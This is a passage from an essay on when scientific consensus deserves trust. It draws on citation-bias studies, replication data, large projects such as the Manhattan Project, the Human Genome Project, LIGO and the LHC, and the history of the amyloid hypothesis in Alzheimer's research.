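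Ten of the papers mattered most because they reported relevant experiments. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened it. In three of these six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. The ten papers received 214 citations, and 94% of these went to the four supportive papers. The supportive papers averaged about 50 citations each, and the critical ones about two.

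The supportive papers do not seem to have been cited more because they were better. Greenberg points out that they did not report how many fibres were affected, and that their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Hostility to rival laboratories can't be the whole explanation either. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones, and its members never again cited one of those two, though they cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

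He describes several ways in which the belief grew:

- Amplification: authors cited reviews and other papers that had no data on the question. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all the chains of citation.
- Diversion: one paper had found none of the protein in three patients out of five and only a few affected fibres in the other two, and three later papers cited it as confirmation.
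- Transmutation: a paper suggested that the protein might build up before other damage appears, and later papers cited it as having shown this.

The habit extended to grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 successful proposals and received nine, eight of which contained biased citation or an invented fact.

Some of his figures sound more dramatic than they are. He counts 220,553 supporting chains of citation, up 777-fold in eleven years, but the number of citations rose only sevenfold. Chains multiply whenever papers cite papers that cite other papers, whether or not the claim is true. He also simulated a literature in which everyone who cited the supportive results also cited the critical ones, and five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities. Adding citations to a paper raises its standing, so the simulation shows how large the imbalance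 was but adds little to the evidence that the imbalance shaped belief.

Greenberg detected dependence. Over 200 papers rested largely on four from one laboratory, and the belief would have spread in much the same way if it had been false. He did no experiments on the protein and says that he studied belief in the claim, not its truth. He also chose the case himself, so it can't show how common the problem is. A later group found a similar pattern in the literature on removing lung tumours that have spread from bowel cancer. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that they traced the citations of 51 follow-up studies and found that an article questioning the operation's effectiveness received only two. They call the rest a "feeding frenzy" among believers, so they were hardly neutral, but readers can check the counts.

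Citation networks can also understate dependence. An author may learn of a result from a review and then cite only the original paper, which makes it look as if two people had read the original and reached the same view of it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* proposes finding such cases by looking for pairs of papers with suspiciously similar wording and overlapping reference lists.

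### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. A leading scientist's influence is a plausible social cause of agreement that operates regardless of the evidence, but its effect is hard to measure because influential people tend to work in thriving fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, addressed this problem by studying early deaths. They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

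After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by roughly 5%, though that increase could be due to chance. Judging by citations, the new work was good. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while their least cited papers did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew on more recent research and on other literatures.

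Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking their rivals' grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the relevant grant panels, and only three edited journals. Outsiders may instead have preferred not to compete with a famous expert. The effect was larger where the dead scientist had been more eminent. It seemed smaller where the remaining researchers formed a tight group, but that difference could easily be chance.

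The result shows that a subfield's choice of problems and methods depended partly on who was alive, which has no bearing on which problems were most worth studying. But the newcomers did not generally overturn what the subfield believed. They brought different ideas to its usual topics, and they wrote less in the areas they came from, so science as a whole did not produce more. Planck's remark was about how truths come to be accepted, and Azoulay and colleagues mention that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. Their own study can show that a field depended on one person, but not whether that person was wrong about anything.

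### Do close-knit communities make more mistakes?

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared the claims with results from an American programme that used robots to measure how thousands of drugs change gene activity. A claim counted as replicated if the programme measured a change in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

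Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, only slightly more than chance would predict. Danchev and colleagues then excluded the claims for which the robots' results varied too much between conditions. Among the rest, claims supported by a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance would predict, and the best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, did so 45.5% more often. Repeated support in the literature was therefore some evidence that a claim would replicate.

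For 2,493 claims supported by several papers, they also measured how much the papers had in common and how far a few people dominated the work. The odds ratios below compare the highest value of each measure in the sample with the lowest.

| Feature of the papers behind a claim | Odds ratio for replication | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1 to 59.3 |
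| Different authors | 6.3 | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Different methods | 6.3 | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Different earlier papers cited | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Dominance by a few authors | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

An odds ratio of 0.36 is a large effect. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 52% chance. Danchev and colleagues estimate that a widely supported claim studied only by a centralised community is about as likely to replicate as a claim that appears in a single paper, as one would expect if results that share their errors add little to each other. Papers with an author in common, which are less independent, also agreed more often than papers by separate teams (98.9% compared with 88.9%).

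The five measures overlap heavily. When Danchev and colleagues put them into one model, the amount of support and the dominance of a few authors accounted for most of the effect, so the table does not describe five separate advantages. Cause and effect could also run the other way. True claims may attract scattered communities, because a drug's effect on a gene is easier for unrelated laboratories to find when it is strong and obvious. This matters a great deal to a funding agency considering breaking up successful teams, but less to an outsider who only wants to know which claims to trust, because a scattered community can be a sign that a claim is true without being the cause of its reliability.

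A replicated result can also be false. The robots worked with human cells in dishes, as many of the original researchers did, and both could be wrong about what a drug does in a patient. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* simulates communities of scientists choosing between models, and in its simulations results could be confirmed many times without the community converging on the truth. Still, of all these studies, the robot study comes closest to detecting error, though it does so for a whole class of claims and can't identify which ones are false.

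Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that scientists who share methods, data and colleagues understand and trust each other's work more, so they feel surer of their common results even as those results become less independent. Evans was also one of the three researchers who did the drug study, and the chapter draws on that study, so the chapter is more an interpretation of the same evidence than a second confirmation. Duede and Evans accept that scientists could not work without such trust, since nobody can check everything a modern laboratory does. But if they are right, a close-knit group's confidence is a poor guide for outsiders, who would learn more from a result obtained by people who have never worked with any of the group's members.

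## When has concentrating a field on one programme paid off?

A large coordinated project deliberately creates a close-knit, centrally funded community, and outsiders have most reason to discount agreement within that kind of community. Some of these projects have still been very successful. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in under three years, the Human Genome Project sequenced most of human DNA, LIGO detected gravitational waves, and the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson.

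All four projects began as agreements on an agenda, so it helps to ask what the participants agreed on, what they left open, and how anyone would have noticed that the project was failing.

### Four routes to a bomb

The physicists behind the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, agreed on the goal long before they agreed on how to reach it. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Uranium-235 behaves chemically just like the much commoner uranium-238 and weighs almost the same, so separating them is very difficult. By 1942 American teams were working on four routes:

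- Gaseous diffusion: pump a uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster.
- Electromagnetic separation: send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more.
- The centrifuge: spin the gas so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.
- Plutonium: make this new element from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor, then extract it chemically.

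According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion for making atomic bomb fuel in July 1941 and dismissed the other three methods. The Americans who reviewed the options in May 1942 could not tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production as fast as possible. That autumn the project's scientific committee considered relying on the electromagnetic method alone, until James Conant, the president of Harvard, talked its members out of it. They dropped only the centrifuge, because vibration kept breaking its parts.

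Suppose each of the four routes had a 40% chance of working in time. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. But all four shared the risk that a bomb might not explode properly, whatever it contained. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of a technical history of the Los Alamos laboratory, physicists in April 1943 had still not measured how many neutrons a fast chain reaction releases, and an unfavourable result could have ruled the bomb out. Even a 10% chance of that, far more than the physicists expected, would lower the overall chance of success only from 87% to about 78%.

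Every surviving route then ran into trouble. The magnets of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, short-circuited, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shut the first unit down in December 1943. Nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion, and by mid-1944 even the British had given up on it.

Help came from a fifth method, thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate the two kinds of uranium. The project's leaders had passed it over in 1942 as too slow. Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the US Navy, which President Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using Abelson's slightly enriched uranium as raw material for the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant 20 times the size of Abelson's running. By early 1945 the electromagnetic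 plant was making weapon-grade uranium, partly from material that the two diffusion plants had already enriched.

Keeping several routes open clearly helped, but the project's managers deserve only part of the credit. Thermal diffusion survived because another organisation had its own budget and didn't need their approval.

### Giving up the plutonium gun

The designers at Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another inside a gun barrel. They also considered a less familiar idea, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. According to the Department of Energy's online history of the Manhattan Project, William Parsons, who ran weapons engineering, gave implosion a low priority because the gun seemed so simple. Seth Neddermeyer ran the early implosion tests in relative obscurity.

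The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor would contain some plutonium-240. This form gives off neutrons spontaneously, so the chain reaction in a gun-type bomb would start too early and the two pieces of plutonium would melt before they met. Measurements on plutonium from a trial reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed that it contained plutonium-240. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun, although implosion still seemed unlikely to work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion that month, and the first implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

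Los Alamos could change course this quickly because a measurement had shown that the favoured design would fail, and because somebody was already working on the alternative. Without Neddermeyer's neglected experiments, and the mathematician John von Neumann's advice in late 1943 on how to improve them, the laboratory would have had to start from nothing.

The participants did not need to be optimistic. The chemical company DuPont thought the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low, but agreed to build the plants anyway. Its engineer Crawford Greenewalt also reluctantly chose a water-cooled reactor designed by physicists in Chicago over the company's own helium-cooled design.

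American leaders agreed to build an atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany was ahead. According to Gosling, however, the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The fear was reasonable on the evidence available in 1942, so the agreement could be warranted even though it rested partly on a false belief. Germany's lack of progress also means that the project never faced the competition that originally justified it.

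The Manhattan Project's speed would be hard to reproduce in peacetime. Groves told the reactor designers that time was worth more than money and that even a wrong decision was better than none. He spent about $2.2 billion, mostly without public scrutiny, and could afford to build several expensive plants at once, while most fields have to choose which approaches to fund.

### "Mediocre science and terrible science policy"

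Biologists never agreed on the Human Genome Project the way bomb physicists agreed on their goal. The plan was to read the order of all three billion chemical letters in human DNA. According to *Early Skirmishes*, part of a history of the project, most biologists first learned of the idea in 1986, when the Nobel laureate Renato Dulbecco claimed in an article that it would speed up progress against cancer. Leroy Hood, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, told Time for *The Gene Hunt* that when he first heard the proposal he thought the man behind it was crazy.

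In February 1990 the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner wrote to the acting director of the National Institutes of Health, asking him to curtail the project. Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, counts 55 people from 33 institutions who joined the campaign. They made several objections:

- Origins: Rechsteiner (1990) argued that the project did not arise from any broad agreement among scientists that they needed the sequence. Davis, another critic, complained that an administrator at the Department of Energy had promoted it.
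- Junk: about 95% of human DNA does not code for proteins, and many biologists thought it had no function.
- Medicine: researchers had found the genes for cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy with a rough map of the genome. The Nobel laureate Christian Anfinsen wanted to start by sequencing the regions linked to disease.
- Training: sequencing was repetitive work for technicians and would teach young scientists little.
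- Cost: the project would take $200 million a year for 15 years, which could otherwise pay for 1,000 ordinary research grants.

The number of letters overstates the independent opposition. Altmann (1990), a graduate student at Berkeley, said that a copy of Rechsteiner's letter had prompted him to write and that he agreed with its arguments. Dissenters can copy each other just as a majority can. Rechsteiner believed an overwhelming majority of biologists disliked the project, but he cited no survey.

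Even so, the critics were competent and had serious arguments, and the project went ahead without convincing them. *The Human Genome Project*, a history of the policy decisions from 1986 to 1990, describes the opposition as intense and attributes the programme largely to molecular biologists and human geneticists. So the case shows that a concentrated project can succeed without a consensus in its field. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a whole field commits entirely to one approach, since biologists outside the project continued with other work.

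### Two ways to sequence a genome

No machine can read a human chromosome from end to end, so researchers read many short stretches and join them where their ends overlap. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to assembling a jigsaw puzzle. Researchers disagreed about how to keep the assembly manageable.

The public project worked clone by clone: its researchers cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters, copied each piece in bacteria, mapped roughly where it belonged, and then sequenced it. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* calls the early form of this approach extremely slow and laborious. The alternative, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, is faster and skips the mapping step. Researchers break up the entire genome at random, sequence the fragments, and use a computer to put them in order. However, human DNA contains many long repeated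 passages, and a fragment from one of them could fit in several places.

According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, news broke in May 1998 that a new company, later called Celera, would race the public project using the shotgun method. Celera's founder, Craig Venter, aimed to finish within three years, which *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* puts at four years ahead of the public project. The public project's leaders responded by asking for more money and prioritising a rough draft of the whole genome.

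The public project and Celera published drafts of the human genome in the same week of February 2001. *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* points out that Celera had combined its own fragments with the public project's data. The two drafts were therefore not independent, and an error in the public data could have entered both. For the same reason, Celera's draft was a poor test of whether the shotgun method could have worked alone.

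Competition from Celera showed that the public project could go faster than planned. Better sequencing machines arrived at the same time, so the speedup was not all due to Celera. But the public project's leaders reordered their work within months of Celera's entry, which they had not done in the eight years before it.

### What the genome project delivered

NHGRI, the American agency that led the Human Genome Project, announced in April 2003 that the project had met or surpassed all its goals. The agency had told Congress that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It cost $2.7 billion and finished two and a half years early. Rechsteiner had predicted delays and overruns, and had asked what anyone could do if the researchers said after 15 years that they were only half finished. He was wrong about this, partly because anyone could count how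 many letters of DNA the researchers had sequenced.

The Human Genome Project's "finished" sequence covered just over 92% of the genome, as much as the technology of the time allowed, according to yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* Researchers published the complete sequence in 2022. The missing 8% was largely repetitive DNA, the hardest part to sequence. It was sensible to stop there, but it means that meeting all the project's goals was less impressive than it sounds.

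The critics' scientific objections have a mixed record. They were right that little of the genome codes for proteins (about 2%, Utz writes), but some of the rest helps control genes. Janet Stavnezer, who called most of the genome junk in her 1990 letter, has since praised the project as important and wonderful. The training objection also looks weak, because the work drew in computer engineers, statisticians and mathematicians as well as technicians.

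The project's medical promises helped it win public money, but they are much harder to assess because, unlike the sequence, they had no clear end point. Dulbecco claimed that the sequence would speed up progress against cancer, but he gave no deadline or measure, and cancer research would have advanced anyway.

### LIGO and the Big Dog

LIGO's founders agreed on a method as well as a goal. After other physicists failed to confirm Joseph Weber's claims that he had detected gravitational waves with metal bars, some groups built colder and more sensitive bars. The US National Science Foundation instead put most of its money for detecting the waves into interferometers. At each of LIGO's two observatories, in Washington State and Louisiana, a laser beam splits and travels down two perpendicular arms four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other by far less than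 the width of a proton, which puts the returning beams slightly out of step.

A gravitational-wave interferometer responds to a wide range of frequencies, whereas a bar detector responds mainly near the frequency at which it naturally vibrates. That was a good reason to prefer interferometers, but the preference left LIGO without a serious rival in the United States, so its members had to test their own work.

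They agreed that a few trusted colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the detectors. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, with the rising pitch that physicists expect when two very dense objects spiral together. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the team called it the Big Dog. The account in the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes what they did over the next six months:

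- They alerted telescopes, which found no matching flash of light.
- They looked for faults that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart, and found no plausible one.
- They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. The run had lasted about 15 months, so the chance of it happening during the run was at most about 1 in 5,600.
- They wrote a paper claiming evidence for the first direct detection, and a separate committee checked the work.

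The members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, the organisers opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was a fake.

LIGO (2017), a talk given at the observatory, explains why the secrecy was useful. Whether physicists dreamed of a Nobel Prize or assumed the signal was planted, they had to consider that they might be wrong.

The exercise showed that the team could find a signal when there was one, a kind of positive control that Palmer's search for stomach bacteria had lacked. It also exposed mistakes in the organisers' software. The analysts had identified two black holes, but the organisers had simulated a black hole and a neutron star, a smaller and less dense remnant of a dead star. The software was outdated, which caused the mismatch, and it also contained a sign error that put the source in the wrong part of the sky.

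A less publicised result suggests that the team would probably have missed a signal as strong as the Big Dog but of an unexpected shape. The team ran one search that compared the data with predicted signals from mergers, and another that looked for any sudden burst. Hayama (2011) reports that, in the burst search, noise would produce an event like the Big Dog once in 3.27 years, which was too often to count as a detection. The threshold was once in eight years.

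### September 2015

On 14 September 2015, after engineers had made the detectors much more sensitive, another signal arrived. A team member recalls in LIGO's *New Territory* that he immediately assumed someone had planted it. But the software for planting signals was not ready, and a check found no trace of a planted signal.

The collaboration still had to consider fraud. LIGO acknowledged in an internal report that planted signals are secret "only by convention", since any member willing to break the rules could look for them. The investigators then considered a disturbance at both sites, a hardware fault or hack, and an unauthorised injection. They were more suspicious of their best result than most scientists are of theirs, and they had practised on the Big Dog, an earlier planted signal.

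In February 2016 the team announced that two black holes had merged, with masses 29 and 36 times that of the sun (telescoper, 2016, *LIGO*). In the detection paper, the team estimated that noise would imitate the signal less than once in 203,000 years. This time the general search found the signal too.

The detection also resolved part of the old argument about bar detectors. The signal's frequency rose from about 35 to 250 cycles per second, but the best bars responded at around 900, so they would have missed it no matter how long physicists ran them.

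The two LIGO detectors shared a design and a team, so in 2015 an outsider could still worry that they also shared an error. In August 2017 LIGO and its European partner Virgo detected two neutron stars merging, and a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays about two seconds later. Telescopes then found the glowing debris, and neither that light nor the gamma rays could have come from a fault in an interferometer.

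Failure would have been much harder to recognise than success. In 2011 the LIGO collaboration wrote that the improved detectors would certainly find gravitational waves, but its forecast from the year before ranged from 0.4 to 400 detected neutron-star mergers a year, with 40 as the most likely figure. A year without a detection would have been almost impossible at the most likely rate, but at the lowest rate there was a 45% chance of detecting none in two years. LIGO could therefore have run for several years without detecting such a merger, and its supporters could reasonably have asked for more time.

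### Two experiments, one particle

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring. Physicists agreed to build a single machine, but they put two general-purpose experiments on it, ATLAS and CMS. Separate teams of about 3,000 people designed them with different magnets and detectors, and analysed their data separately.

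Their main target was the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the mechanism that gives other particles mass. In July 2012 both teams announced that they had found a new particle that looked like it. These are the values from the papers they published soon afterwards, in GeV, a unit of mass slightly larger than that of a proton:

| Experiment | Mass | Chance of so large an excess from background alone |
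|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 126.0 ± 0.6 | about 1 in 600 million |
| CMS | 125.3 ± 0.6 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

The masses differ by 0.7, and the typical difference expected from the quoted errors is about 0.85. The Birge ratio is therefore about 0.8, so there is no sign that either team steered towards the other's answer. The teams shared the proton beams and much of the theory and simulation software, so their results were not completely independent. But in the clearest signals each team saw a narrow peak above a smooth background in its own data, and a faulty simulation could hardly have created the same peak in two different detectors.

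The search for the Higgs could have been informative even if it had failed. The theory did not give the particle's mass, but it did predict how often a Higgs of any given mass should appear, so physicists could rule out one range after another. By the end of 2011 they had excluded most of the possible masses, leaving only those between about 115 and 130 GeV. Excluding those as well would have ruled out the simplest version of the theory. Even without a Higgs, the collider had a good chance of finding whatever took its place, because without either one the equations give probabilities above 100% for some collisions at energies of around 1,000 GeV, which the collider could explore.

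Two experiments can still agree by chance when the evidence from each is weak. In December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams at the Large Hadron Collider both reported a slight excess of events near 750 GeV. Neither excess came close to the usual standard for a discovery, but theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what new particle might be responsible. By August 2016 both teams had several times as much data, and the excesses had disappeared.

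### The particles that did not appear

Many physicists also expected the collider to find the heavier partners that supersymmetry predicts for every known particle. Partners not much heavier than about 1,000 GeV would help to explain why the Higgs is so light, and one of them might make up dark matter. ATLAS and CMS have searched for more than a decade and found none. The gluon holds protons together, and in the simplest scenarios its partner would now have to weigh more than about 2,000 GeV.

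Heavier partners could still exist, so how much this failure counts against supersymmetry depends on how strongly the theory predicted light ones. Suppose a physicist in 2008 gave supersymmetry a 50% chance of being true. If the collider had an 80% chance of finding partners if the theory was true, the failure lowers the physicist's 50% to about 17%. If the collider's chance was only 30%, the 50% falls to about 41%. Physicists who had promised an early discovery should have lost more confidence in the theory than those who had not.

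Comparing the Higgs with supersymmetry is a useful test of the markers because the same people looked for both with the same machine. The theory that included the Higgs had already made striking novel predictions, including the masses of two particles that CERN found in 1983. Precise measurements of other particles also suggested that the Higgs would be lighter than about 160 GeV, which turned out to be correct.

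Supersymmetry had no such record. Its supporters relied on the lack of an equally attractive rival and on unexpected benefits. For example, if the partner particles exist, the strengths of three of the fundamental forces become almost equal at very high energies, though nobody had designed the theory to do this. These are two of Dawid's arguments for string theory. Someone judging the two ideas by their records of novel predictions would have ranked them correctly, while someone relying on the other two arguments could have expected both to be confirmed. One pair of cases can't settle how reliable the arguments are, especially since physicists had also thought the Higgs mechanism had no good alternative and were right.

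Most physicists agreed that supersymmetry was worth looking for, without claiming to know it was true. The Large Hadron Collider would have been worth building for the Higgs alone. The agreement to search was therefore better justified than some physicists' confidence that supersymmetry would be found quickly.

### What else could the money have bought?

A project can reach its goal and still have been a poor use of the money. Rechsteiner wrote that $200 million a year could fund about 10 sequencing centres or 1,000 small grants. Over 15 years, the small grants would add up to 15,000 grant-years. We know what the centres produced but can't compare it with what the small laboratories would have discovered.

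Defenders usually answer by listing a project's benefits. Utz, for example, credits the genome project with free data sharing and with making large teams respectable in biology. These benefits are real, but they need to be compared with what the field would have discovered without the project, which critics can only imagine.

Some cases allow a narrower comparison between different ways of reaching the same goal, though they can't show whether the goal was the best one to pursue. The Manhattan Project's parallel routes show roughly what would have happened if the Americans had taken the British advice of 1941 and backed gaseous diffusion alone. The diffusion plant was still being tested for leaks in the winter of 1944–45 and had never produced weapon-grade uranium by itself, so there would probably have been no bomb by August 1945. More engineers might have solved the barrier problem sooner,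 but a crash programme had already struggled with it. Celera and the resonant bars provide similar evidence about other ways to sequence a genome or detect gravitational waves.

The objection is also stronger against some projects than others. A half-built interferometer detects nothing, and nobody can build a collider with a thousand small grants, so physicists had to concentrate their money or give up on those questions for the time being. But a genome is easy to divide. Biologists could have started with the regions linked to disease, as Anfinsen suggested, and stopped when the next region no longer seemed worth the price. The best reply is that the project's huge scale helped make sequencing cheap, which also benefited small laboratories, but sequencing might have become cheaper anyway.

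These four projects are also famous because they succeeded. Rechsteiner's letter mentions one that did not, Project Mohole, an American plan to drill deep into the earth that the government abandoned. The four successes can show how concentration succeeds, but to learn how often it does, one would need a list of large projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

None of this affects the evidence for the discoveries. The evidence for the Higgs boson, for example, would be just as strong even if spending the money on malaria would have done more good.

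### Where each project fell short

The four projects have three helpful features in common, though only the Manhattan Project clearly had all of them:

| Project | Checkable end point | Internal rivalry | Freedom of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes, a bomb that explodes | Strong, between production routes and bomb designs | High |
| Human Genome Project | Yes for the sequence, no for better health | Weak until an outside company appeared | Moderate |
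| LIGO | Clear for success, slow for failure | Between methods of analysis, not types of detector | Low |
| Large Hadron Collider | Clear for the Higgs, one-sided for supersymmetry | Strong, between ATLAS and CMS | High for the detectors, none for the collider |

The end point looks like the most important of the three. LIGO succeeded with hardly any freedom of method, and the genome project managed for eight years without a serious competitor. But to convince sceptics, each of the four needed a result, such as an explosion in the desert or a burst of gamma rays, that did not depend on its members' opinion of their own work.

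Rivalry seems to matter most when outsiders cannot repeat the work. No other laboratory has a collider powerful enough to check CERN's results, so it was worth paying for two detectors. LIGO had no rival detector of comparable sensitivity in 2015 and used planted signals as a partial substitute.

Freedom to try different methods matters most when nobody knows which will work, as was the case for the bomb designers. LIGO's founders had a physical reason to expect interferometers to do better than bars, so they could more safely commit to one approach. This was still a gamble, because no other detector was ready to replace interferometers if they weren't sensitive enough.

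## When has concentrating a field on one programme misled it?

For about thirty years, research on Alzheimer's disease concentrated on one theory, and researchers still disagree about whether that was a mistake. The field has never had a clear end point. The disease develops over decades, and when a drug fails, researchers can blame the drug, the dose, the choice of patients or the theory.

### The amyloid hypothesis

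In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the brain of a woman who had died with dementia. It had clumps between the nerve cells, now called plaques, and tangled fibres inside the cells. The plaques consist mostly of β amyloid, a fragment that enzymes cut from a larger protein called APP. The tangles consist of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which holds that a build-up of β amyloid leads to the tangles, the death of nerve cells and dementia.

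The best evidence for it is genetic:

- People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene. Nearly all of them have plaques by the age of 40, and most develop dementia if they live long enough. One woman whose extra piece of the chromosome did not include the APP gene died at 78 without the disease.
- In 1991 Alison Goate, Hardy and colleagues found a mutation in the APP gene in a family whose members developed Alzheimer's disease in middle age.
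- In 1995 geneticists traced many other inherited early cases to two genes called presenilins. Biologists later found that presenilins form part of an enzyme that cuts β amyloid out of APP.
- In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a rare variant of the APP gene that reduces the production of β amyloid by about 40% in cells. People who carry it are less likely to get the disease.

Dementia can't change the genes a person was born with, so these results show that the amyloid isn't merely an effect of the disease. The presenilin discovery was also a novel success, since Hardy and Higgins could not have used it to build their hypothesis.

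Inherited early cases make up less than 1% of Alzheimer's cases. The genetic evidence shows that abnormal amyloid can start the disease. It is weaker evidence that amyloid starts the disease in most old people who have it, and very little evidence about whether removing amyloid helps someone who already has symptoms. Pathologists also knew by the 1990s that many old people with plaques have no dementia, and that tangles match the severity of symptoms better than plaques do.

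### Twenty years of failed trials

In 2002 the drug company Elan stopped a trial of a vaccine against β amyloid because about 6% of the vaccinated patients developed brain inflammation. Holmes and colleagues (2008) later examined the brains of eight vaccinated patients who had died. Seven had severe dementia before they died, including those whose plaques were almost completely gone.

Other companies tried to block the enzymes that produce β amyloid. Eli Lilly abandoned semagacestat in 2010 after patients on it did worse than patients on placebo. Merck's verubecestat lowered β amyloid in the spinal fluid by more than 60% but did not help patients with mild to moderate disease. These enzymes also act on other proteins, so blocking them may have done harm that hid a benefit.

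The largest group of trials tested antibodies that bind to amyloid. Several failed, but *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) points out that bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab did not clear plaques. In one of the bapineuzumab trials, over a third of the scanned patients who lacked APOE4, the main genetic risk factor for the disease, had no significant amyloid to clear.

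Supporters of the hypothesis could therefore reasonably say that trials of these antibodies had never tested it. Palmer's search for stomach bacteria had the same weakness. But this defence is also embarrassing, because companies spent years and billions of dollars on large trials that could not show whether removing plaques helps. Supporters also argued that treatment had come too late, since amyloid builds up for about twenty years before symptoms appear. In Lakatos's terms, they were changing the protective belt to save the hard core. That change would be progressive if earlier treatment worked, but few trials had tested this.

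Biogen's aducanumab did remove plaques. The company stopped both of its large trials in March 2019 because they seemed certain to fail, then announced that further data made one of them a success. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 2021, although none of the agency's 11 outside advisers had accepted that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

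### Did rival ideas get a fair test?

For *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure for decades*, the journalist Sharon Begley (2019) interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had worked on explanations of Alzheimer's other than amyloid. They described rejected papers, refused grants and investors who would fund only amyloid research. Their accounts agree, but Begley was looking for people with this complaint, and researchers whose proposals were weak might say much the same.

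Funding is a rough measure of concentration. Charles Piller (2022) reported in *Blots on a field?* that the US National Institutes of Health was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mention amyloid, about half of its Alzheimer's funding. Many of those projects presumably didn't depend on the amyloid hypothesis, so the share that did was smaller. Drug companies also chose their own targets, though they all relied on the same genetic evidence.

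Researchers took a long time to test one rival hypothesis, that herpes viruses contribute to Alzheimer's disease. In 1991 Ruth Itzhaki, a British biologist, and her colleagues reported viral DNA in old people's brains. In 2025 American researchers reported that, in a randomised trial of 120 patients, those given valacyclovir, a cheap antiviral drug, declined faster than those given a placebo. Later that year Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug with effects on inflammation, had not slowed the disease in two trials with about 3,800 patients.

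The neglected rivals have not done well so far, and funding them earlier might not have produced a treatment. But it would have produced these negative results sooner, and the field could then have moved on to other ideas.

### What rested on the Lesné paper

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota published *A specific amyloid-β protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*. They reported that a cluster of amyloid-β molecules called Aβ*56 appeared in genetically altered mice at about the time the mice began to forget. They also reported that injecting it into healthy young rats made the rats' memory worse.

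Piller reported that Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, had found signs of altered images in the paper. *Nature* retracted it in June 2024. Ashe accepted that images had been manipulated but maintained that the paper's conclusions were sound. Lesné did not agree to the retraction.

The amyloid hypothesis was 14 years old when the paper appeared, and its genetic support does not depend on the paper. Some news reports were therefore wrong to suggest that the whole hypothesis had rested on fraud. None of the antibodies in the large trials was designed to remove Aβ*56 specifically, and companies would almost certainly have run the same trials if the paper had never existed.

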